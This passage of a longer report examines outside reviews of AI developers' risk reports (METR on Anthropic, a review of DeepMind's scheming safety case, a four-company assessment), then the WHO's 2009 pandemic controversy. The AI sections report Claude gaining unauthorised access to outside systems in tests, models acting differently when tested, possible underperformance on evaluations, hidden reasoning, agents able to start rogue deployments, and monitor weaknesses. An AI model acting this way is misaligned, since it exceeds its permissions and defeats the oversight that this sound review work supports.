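Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. One of the report's four authors was Holden Karnofsky,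 who had earlier assessed MIRI for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic provided over about ten weeks:

- drafts of the report, both with and without redactions
- a draft review by another team inside Anthropic
- sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment
- internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was not dangerously autonomous
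- written and spoken answers to follow-up questions
- answers to an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR wanted Anthropic to confirm

The checklist included the assumptions that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew of a false one could object. METR also arranged to interview staff who had not seen the answers. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

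METR's follow-up questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of misalignment, and it becomes less trustworthy if training has rewarded or punished its contents. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

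METR agreed that the risk was very low. It called an objection "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the conclusion, "significant" if it added real uncertainty, and "critical" if it was likely to change the conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version had 9 minor and 3 significant objections, some of them new, and no critical ones. Two of the significant objections were about whether Anthropic's evidence would have revealed misalignment if it existed. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some harmful actions. METR worried less about these gaps because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

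The public report left out details of how Anthropic filtered its training data, trained its models and changed them between generations. METR compared the two versions and judged the redactions reasonable, since the details would plausibly have helped competitors. The only redactions that mattered to METR's own conclusions were estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR could not verify the computing estimates directly. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had withheld.

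### Claude Opus 4.6: two reviews in March 2026

Anthropic also claimed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of its next reviewed model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of the report dated 11 February. METR also reviewed a revised version that it received on 3 March, but recommended that readers use the first review because it showed METR's view of the report as originally received.

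METR again agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for misaligned behaviour. METR thought the results could have been weakened because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. METR had read an unredacted copy of the report rather than the edited version released to the public.

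Part of METR's confidence came from evidence outside the report, namely that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is reasonable to use, but nobody has it before a release. A reader could therefore conclude that Opus 4.6 was probably safe to release, but not that Anthropic's report was good enough to justify releasing it.

### The report METR found inadequate

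METR made that distinction explicit in May 2026, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's work, the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Such automation could make dangerous technology arrive too fast for people to manage. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

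METR did not think the section adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and wording. It said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

An invented example shows why sample size matters. Suppose a company asks 15 of its researchers whether a model could do their job, and all 15 say no. If 18% of all its researchers would have said yes, the chance of getting no yes answers from a random 15 would still be

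0.82¹⁵ ≈ 5%

The survey was not enough to confidently rule out that nearly a fifth of the staff thought they were replaceable. If one of the 15 had left the question blank, the survey would be even weaker evidence.

More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on AI taking over research completely. AI could greatly speed up research before then, and that could be dangerous too.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own later tests had shown that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those areas.

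After Anthropic prepared changes to its report, METR wrote a second review to cover them. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions. But much of the evidence was private anyway, including internal tests, the survey and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

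### Low risk without good evidence of alignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models up to 15 July, including one that the company kept for internal use. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Nikola Jurkovic had earlier contributed to the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, and Beth Barnes founded METR.

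The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Both judgements can hold because a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned and also able to do enormous damage. The reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 0.5% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The risk is

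0.20 × 0.005 = 0.1%

Someone could reasonably call that risk low, although a 20% chance of serious misalignment is far from ruling it out. If a later model had the same 20% chance of being misaligned but a 10% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk would be 2%, twenty times as high. The verdict on the July models therefore gives little reassurance about stronger ones.

The evidence of limited AI ability has weakened since the pilot, when Anthropic could cite failures on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. By mid-2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were completing some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, though they were much weaker at strategic judgement.

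Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if the company would probably have given it even if the risk were higher.

This review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions to the review, and METR changed only minor wording and part of its method in response to the company's comments. However, Anthropic's public report omitted some examples that had led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the pilot, by contrast, METR had thought the redactions made little difference to readers.

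Preparing for a review can also reveal incidents the company did not know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests, after a faulty set-up left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, its staff discovered transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

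### How fast AI was speeding up research

In May, METR objected that research could speed up before AI fully automated it. In a much larger investigation of this point from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At twice the earlier pace, a year's progress takes six months, and the range corresponds to about four to nine months. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

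METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with the assessment in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on its observations of current ones.

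METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic did so because the details could help other AI developers advance. METR supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

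Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protected the company's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against relying on this kind of private judgement in the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that it was too early to say outsiders were "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules without publishing every receipt. Without such rules, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether a reviewer has interpreted it well.

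### Four companies at once

METR has also tried assessing whole companies instead of individual reports. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

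METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one in February and March 2026, but could not have made it withstand a determined effort by the company to find it and shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

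A company-wide assessment covers models that the public never gets to use, and METR can repeat it without waiting for a new release. METR considers this kind of assessment more promising for misalignment than reviewing one model at its launch. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

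METR was unusually frank about the limits of the arrangement. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with embarrassing results were the most likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look better than it is. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering points that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said it made several of these choices partly because it needed good working relationships. A reader commented beneath the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

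### Six outsiders and a published safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes another team's review, done with almost no help from the developer. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's work. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team otherwise worked from public documents.

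DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and "situational awareness", an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The third statement follows from the first two, so the reviewers concentrated on what the terms meant and how well DeepMind had supported those two premises.

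They could not determine the scope of the case. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. The main claim was broad, but the argument seemed to cover only misalignment, leaving out honest mistakes and misalignment combined with human misuse. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not say whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it, or what future behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

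DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Another team could have chosen a threshold ten times higher and judged the same argument differently.

The reviewers found the evidence for the first premise weak. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. In response, they cited two accidents, neither of which required any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

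The CrowdStrike case is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents at other companies and that its safety case was about deliberate, hidden action. But in its analogy with employees, DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight would prevent severe harm, and both incidents show that it can fail to do so.

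DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers thought these tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities needed to do harm in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not proved that the model was trying its best.

That omission could undermine both halves of the premise at once. Suppose that, despite its poor scores, the model has a 10% chance of having stealth and a 10% chance of having situational awareness (both figures are invented). The chance that it has both is 1% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 10% if lack of effort explains both sets of scores.

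The team tried to show that the system was unsafe, a safety-engineering method meant to offset the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. They also judged the document by the standards of a real deployment decision, although DeepMind may have intended it only as research. They acknowledged that the document's gaps reflected the state of the field, and praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly enough for others to criticise.

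Their recommendations for future reviews include:

- Establish first what decision the case supports, which dangers it covers and how long it remains valid.
- Ask the developer for precise definitions and for a description of the system, its users and its oversight.
- Work out how harm could happen before reading the developer's own analysis, so that its assumptions do not limit the search.
- Go through every step looking for reasons it might fail, and write counter-arguments that the developer can answer.
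- Have reviewers form their own views before discussing them as a group.
- Give trusted reviewers controlled access to evidence that has to stay confidential, and explain publicly what part it plays in the argument.

With closer contact, the reviewers might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it. Their review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in definitions and reasoning without private access. But they would have been very unlikely to find an error like the one in Anthropic's answer about training pressure, which came to light only because METR could question the company.

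### Who chooses the reviewer and controls publication

The arrangements for these reviews differed a good deal:

| Review | What the reviewers could use | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal material, written answers, one staff interview | Could check the review under a nondisclosure agreement; made no changes |
| DeepMind safety case, April 2026 | Public documents | Could comment on a draft |
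| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and private information | Could redact its own information or withdraw, but not veto the final report |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Anthropic on research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact any private information, and removed much of the key evidence |

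A right of veto can affect a review even if the developer never uses it, because reviewers know which findings the developer might object to. METR said that Anthropic's checks had not changed METR's conclusions in the pilot or in the October review. The May finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate gives some reason to think METR was independent, since a reviewer eager to please would probably not have published it.

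Anthropic announced better terms for outside review in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

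METR is the only evaluator at this level. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. One of them, the nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

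Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Donors support METR, but it also needs the companies' cooperation to do this work. METR says companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units by which developers bill for model use. Having worked at an AI developer helps a reviewer know what to ask for, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

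UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic compared the new arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to admit evaluators and which ones to use, and they can choose different ones next time.

The reviews described here were all voluntary. In its safety policy, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators.

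Even if the law required companies to admit reviewers, someone would still have to find enough qualified people. According to Business Standard, Barnes has said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers.

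## The World Health Organization's credibility after the 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, warned of a pandemic that might have been disastrous but turned out fairly mild. Politicians and medical journalists accused the agency of exaggerating, and some critics said it had invented an emergency to enrich drug companies. A committee of experts then spent a year examining what the WHO had done. The agency's problem was the opposite of that of AI developers, who write risk reports to argue that a danger is small.

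### The declaration and the death toll

The virus was a new form of influenza A (H1N1) that came from pigs, and its first known outbreaks were in Mexico in February and March 2009. On 25 April the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an international public health emergency. The agency also had a six-phase scale for pandemics, based on how far a virus had spread rather than how many people it killed. Phase 6, a full pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June, when 73 countries had reported more than 26,000 confirmed cases.

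Nobody yet knew how deadly the virus was. These early counts come from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the review committee's final report:

| Place and date | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 24 April (mostly unconfirmed) | Nearly 1,000 | 59 | About 6% |
| Mexico, 18 May (confirmed) | 3,103 | 68 | 2.2% |
| United States, 18 May (confirmed) | 5,123 | 5 | 0.1% |

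On these figures the virus looked more than 20 times as deadly in Mexico as across the border. Much of the gap probably came from mild cases that Mexican doctors never saw. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, about 24 people or 2.7% of all the patients. If, hypothetically, 100 people were infected for every one in hospital, the death rate among everyone infected would be 0.027%.

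The pandemic killed far fewer people than the WHO had led the public to expect. Fineberg (2014), in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, cites two worldwide estimates, 105,700 to 395,600 deaths and 123,000 to 203,000 deaths. Both count only deaths from respiratory causes, so the full toll was higher. Fineberg compares the total to a relatively mild year of seasonal influenza. But the victims were unusually young, so the pandemic took more years of life than a typical influenza season. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65.

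Before 2009 the WHO had often said that even a mild pandemic would kill between 2 million and 7.4 million people. By 2010 governments were cancelling vaccine contracts and had warehouses full of unused antiviral drugs.

### The dispute over the word "pandemic"

Some governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared a pandemic, so critics paid close attention to a change in how the agency's website described one. From 2003, the top of its page on pandemic preparedness described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO deleted those words on 4 May 2009, about five weeks before it declared the pandemic.

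In *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, Doshi traces the edit to a question from a CNN reporter. The review committee attributed it to a routine check by the WHO's web manager, and said that the old wording referred to a pandemic of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. The H5N1 explanation is doubtful, because Doshi found that the wording was already online in early 2003, when doctors knew of only 18 human cases. The WHO did not announce or explain the edit, so it looked like a secret change to the rules.

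The WHO replied that the deleted words were a description and had never been part of its formal definition. Doshi found that the WHO had no formal definition of an influenza pandemic. Its guidelines of 1999, 2005 and 2009 defined only the phases of a pandemic. The WHO therefore could not have changed its formal definition, but for six years it had told readers to expect a catastrophe.

The decision to declare a pandemic depended on the WHO's guidelines, not on the web page. The WHO had been revising the guidelines since 2007 and published the new version in April 2009, just as the virus appeared. Critics and defenders disagree about what the older guidelines would have allowed. Doshi cites an argument that the virus would not have qualified under the 2005 version, because it was not a new subtype of influenza. The risk-communication advisers Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard argued in January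 2010 that the older versions would have required an earlier declaration, because the new one demanded wider geographical spread. The old criteria were probably too loose to settle the matter, since careful readers can reach opposite answers.

### Advisers with ties to industry

WHO Director-General Margaret Chan took advice from an Emergency Committee of 16 people. The WHO had named only the chair, John Mackenzie, saying that secrecy protected the others from outside pressure. In June 2010 a *BMJ* investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), identified three more members. One had received $3,000 in speaking fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a pandemic vaccine and an antiviral drug.

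Cohen and Carter also examined WHO guidance from 2004, which said that countries planning to use antiviral drugs in a pandemic would need to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, who wrote that section, confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him at the time for lectures and consultancy. He said that experts had filled in declarations of interest for the meeting that led to the guidance. The WHO did not publish them, and Chan's office refused to release them to the journalists.

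Such payments are conflicts of interest, but they do not prove that the money changed anyone's advice. Outsiders could not judge whether it had while the WHO withheld the names and declarations. The WHO's reason for secrecy was also hard to reconcile with its practice of publishing both for its standing vaccine advisers. David Salisbury, who chaired that group, said journalists had abused its members over decisions they had not made.

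The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that then had 47 member states, was conducting its own inquiry. In its report, the British politician Paul Flynn accused the authorities of wasting huge sums of public money and frightening Europeans without justification. According to Mara (2010), in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, Chan answered in an open letter that commercial interests had never entered her decisions, "not for one second".

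### The Fineberg review

By then a review was under way. In January 2010 the WHO's Executive Board had asked Chan, whose own decisions were in question, how to assess the response to the pandemic, and it approved her suggestion of an expert committee. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired it. The committee had to assess the global response, including the WHO's part in it, and the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report dangerous outbreaks. It also had to draw lessons for the next emergency.

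Cohen and Carter doubted the independence of the committee that reviewed the WHO's handling of the pandemic. Of its 29 original members, 13 were on the roster of experts from which the WHO picks its emergency committees. One original member was Mackenzie, whose own committee was under review. He resigned from the review before it finished and also gave evidence to it.

The committee had better access than most reviewers. The WHO let members read its internal documents, although they had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see confidential legal documents. The METR staff who review AI companies have worked under similar terms, but Fineberg's committee also held its main hearings in front of the press. Its witnesses included Flynn, managers from vaccine companies and the editor of the *BMJ*. It published a draft in March 2011 and took comments before finishing the report.

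The committee praised the WHO for identifying the virus quickly, helping affected countries and getting vaccine development started within weeks. It also had a long list of criticisms:

- The WHO had no consistent way to describe how severe the pandemic was, and its six phases were needlessly complex.
- It changed its web pages without explanation and was slow to admit that it had caused confusion.
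- It kept the names of its Emergency Committee secret until August 2010. Five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which the WHO thought serious enough to exclude them.
- It consulted only some members of that committee before moving to phase 5.
- It stopped holding routine press conferences on the pandemic after declaring phase 6, when people most needed information.
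- It sent 78 million doses of vaccine to 77 countries, but most arrived too late to do much good.

The committee found no evidence of malfeasance, and no sign in its interviews or the documents it read that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. The timing also counted against a plot to sell vaccine, because the WHO had delayed phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. This is good evidence against deliberate fraud. But Doshi worried about a subtler influence, in which experts who work closely with drug companies come to favour drugs and vaccines without noticing. The evidence against that is weaker, because such influence would leave little trace in documents.

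The committee's most important conclusion, unrelated to the scandal, was that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" and that tens of millions of people could die in one. Of the 194 countries bound by the health regulations, 128 had answered a questionnaire about their readiness, and only about 10% of those said they had all the required capacities.

Both sides could find support in the review. Chan said the draft had cleared the WHO of declaring a fake pandemic to benefit industry (Intellectual Property Watch, *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic*, 2011). The influenza expert Michael Osterholm, who was not on the committee, told the Associated Press it would be "terribly unfair" to blame the WHO for a response that depended on every country (Cheng, *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*, 2011). Doshi thought the draft asked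 too little, because it called for a suitable range of expertise among advisers without saying whether that included experts outside the influenza field, such as health economists and general practitioners. The final report lists specialists in risk communication and in reviewing evidence, but neither profession Doshi named.

### When a warning is wrong

Like the early fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster never happens. It is wrong if it claims more than the evidence supports at the time. Suppose an agency warns the public whenever the chance of a severe pandemic reaches 10%, and its estimates are perfectly accurate. The chance that its first three warnings are all followed by mild outbreaks is

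0.9³ ≈ 73%

Most people would call that three false alarms, though the agency had made no mistake. Now suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the agency is accurate or that it exaggerates, so that its "10%" really means 1%. After three mild outbreaks, the chance that the agency is accurate should fall only from 50% to

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.99³) ≈ 43%

Sandman and Lanard accused the WHO's critics of ignoring this point and confusing a fake pandemic with a real one that was milder than anyone had hoped.

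The review committee defended the WHO's early caution on the same grounds, arguing that critics could fairly judge it only by what was known at the time. Severity remained very uncertain through the middle of 2009. In August, a council of scientific advisers to the US president also described a possible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, a range whose midpoint was about five times the later estimate of the death toll. The committee's use of the Mexican hospital study is less convincing, because the full results did not appear in a journal until that autumn. But Mexican officials had been worried since April about severe illness in young, previously healthy people.

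Governments had to order vaccine before they could be certain how severe the pandemic would be, because the first doses were not ready until late September, 20 weeks after laboratories isolated the virus. Doshi argues that few people would need convincing to act in a severe pandemic, so governments should match their response to the evidence instead of treating every new virus as a possible worst case. But a government that waited for obvious severity would get its vaccine months too late. Governments could address both concerns by placing orders that they can later reduce or cancel.

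Some of the WHO's other statements were unjustified even given what was known at the time. In 2005 it told the public, as if it were certain, that a pandemic would cause large numbers of deaths, although Doshi notes that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been similar to seasonal influenza. Later, according to Sandman and Lanard, it kept avoiding the word "mild" long after the death toll looked likely to stay far below the WHO's own earlier best case. These communication errors do not make the June declaration unjustified.

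The United States had a clearer false alarm in 1976. A swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, but it never spread widely outside the base. At the time, some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 50 million people, and President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

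Fineberg had written a review of the 1976 vaccination affair with the political scientist Richard Neustadt. Doshi quotes their warning that expert panels "tend toward 'group think' and over-selling", and their advice that competent scientists from outside the group should check the reasoning. Making a vaccine and giving it to everyone are separate decisions. In 1976 the government could have made the vaccine, a reasonable precaution, and waited for a second outbreak before using it.

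### Conceding what critics have right

Sandman and Lanard found the charge of a fake pandemic bizarre but thought the WHO had made it believable. Critics were right that the pandemic had so far been mild and that the WHO had often mentioned severity when describing influenza pandemics, but the WHO would not admit either point. In January 2010 a spokesman told the Associated Press that a pandemic "has nothing to do with severity or number of deaths". Anyone who found the old web page could see that the WHO had once said otherwise, and might then doubt its denials of corruption too.

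They advised the agency to concede the valid points and save its credibility for disputing the false ones. It could have acknowledged that the pandemic was mild so far and that its earlier descriptions had included severity, while denying any interest in helping companies make money. They also thought that public health officials find such concessions harder than corporate polluters do. Journalists punish a company caught in a small distortion, but they tend to excuse well-meaning agencies until their tolerance eventually ends.

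The WHO's own guidelines on communicating during outbreaks, published in 2005, rest on five principles: planning, transparency, announcing early, trust and listening. In the first weeks the agency followed them well, briefing journalists daily and announcing each change of phase as soon as it had decided on one. But it was much more transparent about the virus than about itself. The principles also deal mainly with how to tell people about an outbreak, whereas Sandman and Lanard were concerned with how to respond when people attack the announcement. The WHO first answered the charge that it had rushed to help industry on 3 December 2009, almost five months after critics raised it.

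Fineberg's committee reached a conclusion similar to Sandman and Lanard's. It told the WHO to acknowledge mistakes and to answer unwarranted criticism vigorously, and found that the WHO's failure to acknowledge mistakes had weakened its attempts to answer such criticism. This is sensible advice from experienced people, but nobody has tested it on a case like this one. An early concession might have satisfied doubtful journalists and doctors, but critics who already believed in a conspiracy could have quoted it as a confession.

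### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they say how little they know. They also have trouble getting the press to report uncertainty. In 2009 Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, said that perhaps a third of the world's population could catch the virus. He told reporters that the figure came from past pandemics and asked them not to treat it as a prediction. Headlines announced two billion infections anyway. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later told Cohen and Carter that the WHO had not communicated uncertainty. That criticism is too harsh on Fukuda, though the agency could have corrected the headlines more forcefully.

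Experiments suggest that the fear of losing trust by admitting uncertainty is mostly exaggerated. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone or with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. An agency that can give a range should therefore do so, instead of just saying that a figure might be higher or lower.

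In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) reported experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants who read openly about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but trusted the health authorities more than those who read vague reassurance. The vague message did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. Candour may thus reduce compliance with an agency's advice now, but build trust that the agency will need later.

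Both studies measured people's reactions soon after they read a short text. Neither followed people through months of warnings about a disaster that never came, so they cannot show how much trust the WHO would have kept by being more open in 2009.

### What changed afterwards

The WHO's member states endorsed the committee's 15 recommendations in May 2011, and the agency put them into its work plans. Countries also agreed that year on a system for sharing viruses and vaccines. Other recommendations needed money, including one for an emergency fund of at least $100 million. In a 2014 interview with CIDRAP, Fineberg said he knew of no steps towards creating one. The WHO set up such a fund in 2015, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed more than 11,000 people.

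The WHO also stopped keeping its emergency advisers' names secret. When COVID-19 appeared, it listed the members of the Emergency Committee on its website. The members were divided at their first meeting, on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the WHO declared an international emergency a week later. This time the complaint was that the WHO had acted too slowly, and an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

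The WHO was also overconfident in the opposite direction from 2009. In March 2020, 15 years after it adopted guidelines on transparency, it told the public on social media, as a "fact", that COVID-19 was not airborne. Scientists had not settled the question, and the WHO later accepted that the virus spreads through the air.

Countries amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The director-general must now tell all member countries who sits on an emergency committee. The amendments also create a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The definition therefore includes harm, as the WHO's critics had wanted. But because a high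 risk is enough, the WHO could still declare a pandemic emergency over a disease that turns out to be mild.

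## Disputed estimates of the chance of another pandemic

The arguments of 2009 were about one virus. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on future pandemics, which is easier if they know how often severe ones occur. A company using methods from the insurance industry has estimated a 35% chance per decade of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people. International bodies have used its work in appeals for billions of dollars a year. Researchers at the University of Leeds think the figures are inflated.

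### How the model works

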